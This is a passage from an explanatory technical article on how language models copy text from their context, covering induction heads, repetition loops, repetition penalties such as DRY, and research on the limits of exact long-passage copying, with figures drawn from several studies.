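Models also copy without being asked to. Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, the working that comes before the final answer. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this trace came from the prompt by calculating an overlap rate, the share of all runs of n tokens in the trace that also occur somewhere in the prompt. The models were solving arithmetic problems whose relevant facts were scattered among many irrelevant ones.

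Overlap rose with context length in all seven models. As prompts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the three-token overlap rate rose from 41.5% to 70.8% in Qwen-3.5-Plus, and from 20.0% to 29.7% in Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the rise could be coincidence, since a longer prompt contains more three-token sequences to match. Ten-token sequences are much less likely to match by chance, and their overlap rate reached 52.7% in Qwen3.5-9B at 64,000 tokens.

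More copying was associated with worse results. In DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy was between 55% and 64% when the ten-token rate was below 0.4, then fell to 11% and finally to zero as the rate increased. The traces also grew from about 21,000 tokens to over 58,000. The pattern was the same among problems that required the same number of steps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. It is still unclear whether copying causes the worse results, because a model that can't find the relevant facts might copy the prompt while searching for them.

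In an extreme case, a model had to find the three most common words in a long list of nonsense words. It copied the list until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens, without ever answering. Its output overlapped with the list by 97.6%. Copying the list is a natural way to start counting, but this model had no effective way to stop copying.

What a model copied mattered as well as how much. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and five of the six other models, correct solutions took more of their copied text from the relevant facts than incorrect ones did. Fang and colleagues used this to design a training reward:

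reward = correct answer + 0.1 × overlap with relevant text − 0.3 × overlap with irrelevant text

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the full reward raised three models' average scores on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens by 2.1 to 4.6 points. In the model whose traces were measured, the three-token rate fell from 35.7% to 27.0% on one test and from 27.2% to 22.6% on another.

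Neither overlap term worked alone. Rewarding overlap with relevant text made the models copy more of everything and lowered their scores. Penalising overlap with irrelevant text also lowered the average score of the model tested, perhaps because it discouraged useful quotation too. Combining the two improved the choice of what to copy, which a general penalty on copying cannot do.

### Training that encourages blind copying

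Developers can also accidentally teach a model to copy from the wrong place. In *in-context fine-tuning*, they train an existing model on prompts that contain worked examples, so that it learns to use new examples later. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing these examples, mainly for translation. One method always picked the examples most similar to the new sentence, another picked examples at random, and a third mixed similar and random examples, sometimes within the same prompt.

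If every example closely resembles the new sentence, copying from any of them tends to help, and checking which one is relevant adds little. To test for this, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the new sentence among the examples, then shuffled the translations so that every example had the wrong one. A model that follows similarity should use the translation attached to the paraphrase, even though it is wrong. The copying score measures how closely the output's wording resembles any of the other translations.

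Models trained only on similar examples had slightly higher copying scores than the others, and they translated less well when the prompt contained no close example. Models trained on random examples gained almost nothing from a relevant example when one was available. Mixed training largely avoided both problems.

The copying score is only a rough guide to everyday behaviour. Prompts with every translation mismatched don't normally occur, and Malu and colleagues present the measure as a stress test. The shuffling also pairs the correct translation with an unrelated sentence, where it counts as one of the "other" translations, so a model that ignores the misleading examples and translates correctly can get a high copying score. The difference in translation quality is better evidence that the choice of examples matters, because it comes from prompts with correctly matched pairs.

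## Why does repetition sometimes turn into a loop?

When a model copies a sentence it has just written, the context contains two copies, and an induction head can read from both to produce a third. Researchers call this *self-reinforcement*. We can see how it builds up using the numbers from the earlier worked examples. Suppose each earlier copy provides one match with a score of 6, another 1,000 positions each score 0, and full attention adds 8 to the logit of a token that starts with a probability of 1%.

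| Earlier copies | Attention on the matches | Probability of the copied token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 29% | 9% |
| 2 | 45% | 26% |
| 4 | 62% | 59% |
| 8 | 76% | 82% |
| 16 | 87% | 91% |

The table leaves out the non-matching positions that each new copy also adds. The head can add at most 8, so the probability levels off at about 97%. A greedy rule gets stuck in a loop well before that, as soon as the copied token is the most probable one at every position in the sentence.

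### Measuring the effect

Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Learning to Break the Loop*, 2022) measured self-reinforcement in a model with 750 million weights trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (Wikipedia, books and random tokens) up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token. More than 90% of tokens were already more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off.

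Natural sentences started with higher probabilities than random ones, and their probabilities also rose faster with repetition. This helps explain why greedy decoding loops so easily, since it always picks the most probable token and so writes sentences the model already finds probable. In one example, the model kept repeating that a lunar crater lies on the edge of some highlands. Only 0.02% of sentences in the training articles repeat the one before.

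Newer models show the same effect. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on sentences repeated up to 200 times. By the end, a typical token in the loop had a probability of at least 99.7% in every model. The chance of leaving the loop during one full copy of the sentence was about one in ten in Llama-3.2-3B and one in 6,000 in Qwen3-8B.

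People are much worse than language models at using repetition to predict the next word. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) reports an experiment in which 100 people saw passages from spoken stories one word at a time, with each passage repeated up to three times, and were sometimes asked for the next word. For one passage, the correlation across words between people's accuracy and GPT-2 Small's was 0.87 on the first pass, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The model was nearly perfect after seeing the passage once, while people improved gradually.

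Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to induction heads, which first become prominent in the sixth of the model's twelve layers. They added a bias towards recent tokens to that layer and fitted it to the human guesses for one passage. The model's accuracy on other passages then moved closer to people's.

The passages in this experiment repeated, so GPT-2's predictions were correct. In a loop, the model produces the repeats itself and then predicts more repetition based on them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people avoid loops because they forget.

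### What produces the first repeat?

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues after the first repeat. One explanation for the first repeat is that models learn to repeat from repetitive training text. Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes the main evidence for this in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on datasets sorted by how repetitive they were, and the amount of repetition in the output correlated strongly with the amount in the training text. They also tested whether the link was causal by blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training.

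Vera Zúñiga's own comparison of 17 models shows that training text alone does not explain looping. Each test started from two random tokens and repeatedly added the model's most probable next token, using only the latest two tokens as context. Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever from 43% of 96 starts, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, although both are transformers of similar size trained on the same corpus, the Pile. Across all sizes tested, the rate was between 37% and 80% for Pythia and 5% or below for GPT-Neo. The larger GPT-Neo models also ended up at a newline more often than at any other token, but they did not keep repeating it.

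The test can't measure self-reinforcement, because a two-token context has no room for copies to accumulate. In four of six models, the endless repeats disappeared when the context grew to 16 tokens. The comparison shows that models trained on the same text can differ in a basic tendency to repeat, but it doesn't refute an experiment that changed the training text and measured ordinary output.

Another explanation is that a model falls back on repetition when it is uncertain what to write, even if the context contains no earlier copy. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, attribute this explanation to Ivgi and colleagues (2024), who found the behaviour more often in smaller models. Mahaut and Franzon then tested whether loops that start on their own work the same way as loops that start from copying.

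Researchers gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and had it continue the text, always choosing the most likely next token. It began repeating itself in 82% of cases. For each loop, they built a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated text. Both prompts led to the same output, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop began.

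The model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start with the natural prompts, whereas with the copying prompts the probability began low and rose quickly. Some attention heads promoted the repetition in only one of the two conditions. Two heads promoted it in both, but with natural prompts they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when the context already contained a repeat. With copying prompts, a few heads also suppressed the repetition, and their number grew with each cycle. With natural prompts, many heads each contributed a little to the repetition, and none noticeably suppressed it.

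This fits a two-stage process in which something other than copying produces the first repeat and copying then takes over. The high initial confidence is partly a result of the method, because the natural loops are text that the model had just picked as most probable after those same prompts. It also doesn't rule out the fallback account, since the uncertainty could have come before the loop began. Mahaut and Franzon also inferred each head's role from its output without removing any heads, and they used only Pythia models.

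### Removing induction heads

If induction heads keep loops going, removing them should stop the loops. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports that this partly works in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took 100 repetitive texts and removed heads at the point where the repetition began. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the number of repetitive outputs, but removing more brought some of the repetition back. Removing random heads also reduced repetition slightly.

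A small independent experiment on GPT-2 Small had the opposite result. Ablating the six strongest induction heads increased local repetition, a score based on how many tokens recur within a short stretch, by 0.31, while ablating six other heads lowered it by 0.02. Removing about four induction heads gave the largest increase. Ablating induction heads also changed the model's top prediction after "The capital of India is" from "home" to "India". The increase in repetition was smaller in GPT-2 Medium.

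This rules out the idea that induction heads cause all repetition. Repeating "India" a few words later is different from repeating a whole sentence in order. Induction heads carry a copied passage forward, whereas many other heads can repeat a single earlier word. Without the induction heads, this single-word copying may determine the output more often. The ablation may also have removed a head that suppresses copying, since the known one in GPT-2 Small matches repeated prefixes, as induction heads do. The experiment didn't test whether long verbatim loops became more common, so it doesn't contradict the result from Llama.

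### Repetition neurons and features

Some researchers have looked for smaller components to switch off. A *neuron* is a single unit in an MLP, and Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 of them, compared with 1,024 attention heads. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models. A text counted as looping if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, and the loop's onset was the start of the second appearance. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons* used this definition to score each neuron:

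score(n) = average activation in the 30 tokens from the onset − average activation in the 30 tokens before it

The researchers then set the 250 highest-scoring neurons in one part of Llama-3.1-8B to zero. In the last fifth of the layers, this cut repetition by up to 40%, but it also damaged few-shot learning. In one task, the prompt labels strings such as "X H X H" as patterned and random strings as unpatterned. Across five such tasks, the share of patterned strings the model recognised fell by 38 to 68 percentage points. Setting neurons in the middle layers to zero also reduced repetition, but recognition fell by at most 7 points.

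Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, looked for *features* linked to loops. Features are directions in the residual stream, learned by a separate network that describes each activation using a small number of them. The researchers compared the same token at its first and last appearance in a loop and kept the features whose activation had grown most. Suppressing these features made Qwen3-8B loop less, and amplifying them made it loop on prompts that it normally handled well.

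Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the features active in loops were also active during harmless repetition, such as when the model repeated a user's request as instructed or restated the options in a multiple-choice question. Training the model to suppress these features could therefore damage useful copying, so the researchers chose another method. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, and training favours those with higher rewards. The researchers amplified the repetition features for one answer in each group to give the model a bad example to learn from. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced loops only modestly, probably because they were too rare for training to penalise them often. With the added examples, loops became very rare in all three models tested.

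The training may still have made the models worse at copying text when asked. None of the six benchmarks measures copying separately, and scores for following instructions were 0.7 to 2.1 points lower after the training than before it.

Xu and colleagues had earlier tried to separate harmful from useful repetition by length. They fine-tuned their model on sentences repeated many times, with a loss that was lowest when each token's probability was a fixed fraction of its probability in the previous copy. With a fraction of one half, a token with a probability of 40% in one copy should have 20% in the next and 10% in the one after. They mixed this with ordinary training, in which names and set phrases recur naturally. Loops became much less common, and general prediction didn't suffer.

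### Deleting the repeated text

Another way to stop a loop is to remove the repeated text that sustains it. As a model writes, software stores the keys and values of past tokens in a *cache* to avoid recomputing them. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions. If these persist, the method deletes the cache entries for the repeated stretch and much of the older text, but keeps those for the first 32 tokens to preserve the instructions.

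On prompts designed to cause loops, two models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs. LoopGuard reduced this to between 1.3% and 2.7%, while pruning the cache all the time only reduced it to about 80%.

Loops stabilise because the model can still read the repeated tokens. The paper attributes this stability to reuse of the cache, but a full cache holds the same keys and values that the model would get by recomputing them. The intervention is good evidence that loops depend on the repeated tokens. But it had to act almost five times per output on average, which suggests that deleting a loop doesn't remove the tendency to start another.

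### When a loop becomes locked

The rule that picks each token can also turn a likely repeat into a certain one. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold p, then samples only from those. If p is 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one kept. Chen and Wang call a position where this happens *locked*.

Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token sentence and gives each token a probability of 99%. If it samples from the full distribution, it has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of completing another copy and a 13% chance of completing ten more. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, it would repeat the sentence forever, because the discarded 1% contains every alternative token. This happens only when the whole sentence is locked, meaning that top-p sampling leaves just one token to choose from at every position. In Chen and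 Wang's tests, half of the sentences had locked after between 5 and 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

Repetition penalties are meant to break loops by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A *presence penalty* subtracts the same amount however often a token has occurred, while a *frequency penalty* subtracts an amount for each occurrence. A token at 99% has log-odds of 4.6, and the 90% threshold corresponds to 2.2. A presence penalty of 1 lowers the token's log-odds to 3.6, which is still above the threshold. A frequency penalty of 0.5 would lower them to 2.1 after five occurrences, just below the threshold, if the alternatives had not already appeared.

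*DRY*, short for "don't repeat yourself", bases the penalty on how long a verbatim match the token would extend. With its standard settings, a match of M tokens costs the next token:

penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2), if M is at least 2

The table shows how many of 150 repeated passages stayed locked through the last ten repetitions measured. Each range covers the eleven models, and every penalty was combined with top-p sampling at 0.9.

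| Method | Passages still locked |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0% |
| Top-p alone | 71–100% |
| Presence penalty of 1 | 19–100% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Frequency penalty, whole context | 0% |
| DRY | 0–2% |

A repetition penalty that stops growing, such as one that counts only the last 64 tokens, can't end a loop if the repeated tokens still score highest after the full penalty. A penalty that covers the whole context can eventually end the loop, but it also penalises every ordinary word. With a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43% of the items requested in list-like prompts, compared with 66% under its usual settings.

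The DRY penalty also stops growing on some text because, to protect formatting, it restarts the match at every newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. These characters are common in lists and in the JSON data format. When Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the locked passages stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% when they inserted one after every eight. They fixed this with a second penalty that triples each time the same continuation recurs. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 under DRY to zero.

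Loops can also last without locks. Sampling at a *temperature* of 0.6, which divides the logits by 0.6 and so favours probable tokens more strongly, never locks a position on its own. Without any truncation, 53 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B still looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 under its usual settings. A tiny chance of escaping a loop often makes no difference within that limit.

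### Why penalties damage requested copying

A penalty depends on which tokens have appeared, so it applies even when the user asks for repetition. Suppose a user asks for a copy of the ferry notice while DRY is on. The penalty grows as the exact copy gets longer. DRY leaves the logits of "The" and "ferry" unchanged, then subtracts 0.8 from the logit of "leaves", 1.4 from "Oban", 2.5 from "at" and 4.3 from "nine". It subtracts 7.5 from the full stop after "nine", which would reduce a probability of 99% to about 5%.

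A block on repeated sequences is stricter still. It prevents the model from choosing any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the context. If the context contains "The ferry leaves Oban", a four-token block prevents the model from writing "Oban" after "The ferry leaves" again.

Chen and Wang asked two models to repeat sentences, paragraphs, choruses and fixed lines a set number of times. Adding DRY, a repetition penalty, reduced success from 95% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 12% in Qwen3-4B. When tasks required the same long note in every record of a table or data file, the models began adding extra spaces to later copies, which broke the match, and every record set scored zero.

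DRY also harms tasks that don't look like copying. On two sets of mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations keep reusing the same expressions. In one solution, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a+5)(b+2) but then gave (a+5)(a+2) as its final answer.

Using only the penalty on recurring continuations, without DRY's penalty on match length, restored the mathematics scores. This penalty applies only after 24 tokens match and the same continuation has already occurred twice, so a single copy of a passage is not penalized. On a stricter set of 160 copying attempts, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times with neither method, 76 times with this penalty, and 29 times with DRY.

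## How accurately can models copy long passages?

Even without a penalty, Qwen3-4B failed 34 of those 160 copying attempts. To copy a passage, a model needs access to the whole original, and at every token it has to find its place again or recognise that it has reached the end. Small error rates also add up over a long passage. If a model copies each token with 99.9% accuracy and errors are independent, it copies 1,000 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need 99.999% accuracy per token.

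### Memory that grows with the text

A transformer keeps the keys and values of every token it has processed, so its memory grows with the text. Some other language models, such as Mamba, compress the text into a state of fixed size. They need less memory and computation on long inputs, but the fixed size limits how much they can copy.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derived the limit by counting. An alphabet of D characters allows D^L different strings of length L. If the state can take only M different values, the model can reproduce at most M of those strings, so on random strings:

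error rate ≥ 1 − M / D^L

A random string of 1,000 lowercase letters contains about 4,700 bits of information. A model whose state holds 4,000 bits will miscopy almost all such strings, regardless of its training.

Real models can have larger states than that. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the limit alone doesn't show that fixed-memory models would fail on passages of normal length. They therefore trained small models to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The best fixed-memory model needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task.

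They also gave existing Pythia and Mamba models a passage of web text twice, followed by the first word of a third copy. The smallest Pythia model, a transformer with 410 million weights, completed the third copy far more reliably than the largest Mamba model, which has 2.8 billion. The Mamba models are slightly better at predicting text in general, so their weakness is specific to copying. Shuffling the words hurt both kinds of model, but it hurt Mamba more, and the largest Mamba model scored zero on shuffled strings of length 300. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a model can store it in less space than shuffled words.

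Small fixed-memory models had no disadvantage in a lookup task where they were given the query before the text. They could then keep the relevant part and discard the rest, whereas copying a whole passage requires keeping all of it.

### How a model loses its place

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by matching the last n tokens it wrote against the original, much as an induction head does. This goes wrong only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the original. For a random string:

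P(some run of n tokens repeats) < L² / D^n

With 300 random letters, this limit is about 20% for runs of four letters and under 1% for runs of five. With only two symbols, the runs would have to be 24 symbols long to bring the limit below 1%.

A transformer trained on random letters seemed to match about five tokens when copying. Planting a duplicate run of up to four tokens in a string hardly changed its accuracy, but duplicates of five or more tokens lowered it.

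Suppose a model has to copy the binary string 0110100 but uses a matching run of only two digits, which is too short. After writing 01, it chooses each further digit by searching the original for the last two digits it has written and copying the digit that follows them.

| Last two digits written | Digit after the first match | Digit after the last match |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |
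| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | end of string | end of string |

If the model always uses the first match, it writes 011011011 and never stops. If it always uses the last match, it writes 0100 and stops three digits short. An attention head that splits its attention between the matches could make either mistake. Matching three digits would solve the problem here, because no run of three occurs twice. But there are only eight possible runs of three binary digits, so every binary string longer than ten digits repeats at least one.

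Copying by position would avoid the ambiguity. The model would work out that the next digit to write is number 57, then read digit 57 of the original. But the distance between a digit and its copy depends on the length of the string. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that rotary encoding, which most current models use, makes it easy to read from a fixed distance but not from one that changes with every input. They proved that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on relative distance can copy all binary strings of up to five digits. Two layers with rotary encoding are enough in principle, even for long strings.

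A two-layer model can implement the method, so Wen and colleagues argue that training steers models away from it. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 100 digits and examined where the attention heads attended. Some heads attended to the markers around the string, which can indicate position. Others attended to places with similar digits nearby. On one string that the model got wrong, the last layer attended to the correct place but also to wrong places close to it. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models find their place using both position and similar nearby digits. That would explain why accuracy falls with both length and repetition, though the attention maps come from a few examples and don't show how much each method contributes.

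### Tests on strings chosen to be hard

Between 11 and 14 June 2026, Wen and colleagues gave two copying tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. In the first, the models copied strings that were 128 to 4,095 symbols long and used only two different symbols. Some strings were about 95% *a* and 5% *b*. Others came from a procedure that starts with one digit, then repeatedly appends a random digit and a copy of everything before that digit. For example, starting from 0 and adding 1, 1 and 0 gives 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010.

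In the second task, the models converted 200 to 500 comma-separated readings from a made-up experiment into a Python list. The readings followed a pattern that repeated every 2 to 10 values, as measurements of a swinging pendulum might.

A single wrong symbol or number counted as a failure. Every model's accuracy fell as the inputs grew, often to well below 50%, even though the inputs fit easily in their context windows. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on binary copying did not remove the problem.

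These figures don't represent everyday copying, because Wen and colleagues chose strings with many repeated parts. They also set Gemini to a low level of reasoning and turned off reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen, so these models had little or no chance to number the symbols or check their output before answering.

Longer strings contain more repetition as well as more chances for error. To separate the two, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the repetition. They repeated a block of m symbols (4, 6, 8 or 10), then flipped each symbol with probability p. The expected share of blocks that survive intact is:

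intact share = (1 − p)^m

With blocks of four, a flip probability of 10% leaves 66% of the blocks intact, and one of 2% leaves 92%. At every block length, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus copied less accurately as the share of intact blocks rose, which is good evidence that repetition itself causes errors.

The cause of these errors is less clear. A model might lose its place among identical blocks, or it might keep its place but miss a rare flipped symbol because hundreds of earlier blocks make the usual symbol so probable, as in a repetition loop. Exact match can't distinguish the two errors, which would need different remedies.

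Stronger models have appeared since June, so these scores may understate what the best models can do now. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same weakness, but not clearly in newer models. In October, Guo, Yang and colleagues tested how well large models copied strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but sometimes failed badly on strings with long runs of one letter, either stopping early or writing far too much. Qwen3.5, which is older than the Qwen model in the June test, wrote 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 *b*s. Tokenisation may add to the difficulty, since a model can read several *b*s as a single token. Wen and colleagues avoided this by choosing symbols that each model reads as one token.

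Models do better on text closer to what people usually copy. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found that versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 70 billion weights perfectly copied passages from recent scientific papers. The same models made occasional mistakes on 500-token paragraphs of randomised *Lorem ipsum*, the mock Latin that designers use as filler.

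Almost all of these mistakes began at an ambiguous token, one with different continuations in different parts of the text. Filler text reuses a small stock of words, so many of its tokens are ambiguous, and some mistakes would begin at one by chance. Scientific prose also has plenty of ambiguous tokens, but its meaning helps a model predict the right continuation. Veitsman and colleagues excluded copies whose length was far from the original's, so their results don't cover the worst overruns.

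### Giving each token a row and a column

Wen and colleagues propose a remedy called *2D-RoPE*, which gives each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position number. The column number goes up by one with each token. After a line break, the row number goes up by one and the column number returns to zero. Half of the numbers in each query and key encode the row, and the other half encode the column. If a prompt contains a string on one line and the model writes its copy on the next, the token to copy is always one row up, in the same column or a fixed number of columns to the side, however long the string is.

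2D-RoPE turns a distance that varies with the input into a fixed one, which a single attention layer can learn. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained on strings of up to 100 digits, copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length. Twelve-layer models copied perfectly at up to 100 times the training length.

Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary language models with each type of encoding on web text, then fine-tuned them on binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of uneven *a*-and-*b*-style strings that the models copied exactly.

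| Weights | Encoding | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Rotary | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730 million | Rotary | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730 million | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | Rotary | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

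Both encodings work well at lengths that occurred in the fine-tuning, but their results differ at longer lengths. At each model size, the two models' average scores on common-sense tests differed by at most 1.2 points, so 2D-RoPE doesn't seem to make a model worse at other tasks.

The method depends on line breaks. When Wen and colleagues separated the original from the copy with an asterisk instead, most of the benefit disappeared. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns where rows begin, still worked on this task. Passages of several lines pose another problem, because the number of rows between each line and its copy equals the number of lines in the passage, so the distance depends on the input again. The experiments used only binary strings that were each on one line.

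Guo and colleagues have the model track position with remainders instead. Each of four attention heads records the distance from the start of the string or of the copy, but only as the remainder after division by one number: 5, 7, 11 or 13. Position 300 becomes 0, 6, 3 and 1. No other position below 5,005 (5 × 7 × 11 × 13) gives the same four remainders, so the model can identify its position even in a string of identical letters.

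Two-layer models trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters were tested on strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters. They copied 98.0% of random strings and 99.8% of strings with a single repeated letter. Accuracy on random strings collapsed just past 5,005 letters, which is strong evidence that the models used the remainders. Six-layer models with standard position encodings averaged below 26% on strings with a single repeated letter near the training limit.

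The same work helps to explain why models fail to stop. If a head spreads its attention over a run of identical tokens, the values it reads are all the same, so their average doesn't change as the run gets longer. The head's output can still depend on the run's length through the share of attention that goes to other tokens, but with limited numerical precision that share eventually stops changing. Guo and colleagues proved that, for certain simple position encodings, adding another identical token then leaves every logit unchanged. A model that correctly writes the last *b* must therefore keep writing *b*. The proof doesn't cover rotary encoding, but models that use it also failed in their experiments.

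### Drift and overrun in real documents

In October 2026, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, published a benchmark that uses realistic documents. It has four tasks:

- Contracts: extract certain clauses from a company filing and put them into a JSON object.
- Scientific papers: quote the passage that describes a procedure, a sample or a statistical method.
- Code: briefly explain a block of Python, then reproduce it.
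- Random keys: copy a made-up key in the format that people use to log in to remote computers.

Zhang and colleagues describe two main types of error. In *drift*, the model writes a wrong token inside the passage. For example, Qwen3-8B wrote a lower-case *p* instead of a capital *P* in the middle of a key but copied the surrounding characters correctly. In an *overrun*, the model copies the passage correctly but continues past the end. A model can also stop too early. When Qwen3-8B had to quote a laboratory procedure, it stopped after the first sentence.

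To study these errors, they measured the *source margin*, which compares the logit of the next token in the original with the logit of its strongest rival:

margin = z(next token in the original) − highest z among all other tokens

Under greedy decoding, the model follows the original when the margin is positive and departs from it when the margin is negative. In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins. Drift typically happened where the margin was slightly below zero, and overruns where the passage had ended but the margin was still slightly above zero. The model was therefore close to the right choice in both cases, but it needed a higher margin to avoid drift and a lower one to avoid overruns.

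### When to start, how far to go and when to stop

Zhang and colleagues built *CopyGen*, an add-on that makes these corrections without changing the model's weights. It uses three small trained networks, one for each decision.

1. Start: CopyGen checks how many of the latest tokens also appear in a row in the original. If there are at least five, the first network decides whether to begin copying.
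2. Length: the second network proposes how many tokens to copy from that point.
3. Stop: the language model reads the proposed tokens, and the third network adds a correction of up to 8, positive or negative, to each margin. CopyGen writes the tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is not above zero.

Suppose the page with the ferry notice continues "Dogs travel free", and a user wants only the two sentences about the ferry and bicycles. The model has written "The ferry leaves Oban at". With invented numbers, the check might go like this:

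| Next token in the original | Margin | Correction | Corrected margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | Copy |
| full stop | 8.2 | 0 | 8.2 | Copy |
| Passengers | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | Copy |
| with | −0.3 | +1.1 | 0.8 | Copy |
| bicycles board first, full stop | 7 or more | 0 | 7 or more | Copy |
| Dogs | 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | Stop |

Without the corrections, the model might write "Passengers carrying bicycles". Even if it avoided that, it would continue with the sentence about dogs.

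A fixed correction can't reduce both drift and overruns. Adding 1 to every margin, for instance, helps against drift but encourages overruns. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on random keys only from 67.2% to 71.2%, while the trained corrections raised it to 90.4%. The proposals are usually too long, and the check shortens them. In the task with scientific papers, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median accepted length was 140.

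The next table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B. Before comparing texts, Zhang and colleagues removed empty lines and spaces at either end, and they ignored uniform shifts in code indentation.

| Task | Original models | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Scientific papers | 62.3 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
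| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 |

After fine-tuning, nearly all of CopyGen's benefit is on random keys, and most of that gain comes from Qwen3-4B, which improved from 56.0% to 90.4%. On the real documents, CopyGen adds less than one percentage point to the fine-tuned models' averages.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exact copying is mainly a problem of control during writing, but the fine-tuning results point at least partly to something else. Training on 658 examples raised the contract score from 13.7% to 95.0%, a larger gain than one would expect if the models had simply been bad at reproducing characters. They probably also had to learn which clauses to include and how to format the answer. In the task with scientific papers, the prompt gives the passage's opening words and describes the information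 it should contain, but doesn't specify exactly where it ends. Some overruns and early stops may therefore reflect reasonable readings of the request.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit this explanation. It copied 99.2% of the random keys and 97.4% of the code correctly, but scored 77.2% on scientific papers and 56.0% on contracts. Its accuracy on long random keys suggests that it has little trouble copying individual characters.

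CopyGen's networks also need training examples, so comparing it with the original models doesn't only compare two ways of decoding. When Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on two types of document and tested them on the third, Qwen3-8B improved from 77.2% to 85.5% on papers and from 80.4% to 94.8% on code, but stayed at 16.3% on contracts.

### Why copying backwards is harder

Induction heads copy the token that follows a match, but a model could also learn to copy the token before it. In the earlier example with two ferries, a previous-token head labels the first "ferry" with "The". An *anti-induction head* at the second "ferry" would attend to the first one and copy "The" from that label. This takes two heads in two layers, as ordinary induction does, and Veitsman and colleagues showed that, in theory, the two directions should be equally hard for transformers.

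In tests, pretrained Llama and Qwen models copied strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits nearly perfectly, even when symbols repeated. They were less accurate when copying backwards. They also consistently retrieved the symbol to the right of a given one more accurately than the symbol to the left. This advantage for the forward direction remained when the prompts contained only examples and no instructions, so it isn't caused by difficulty with words such as "backwards".

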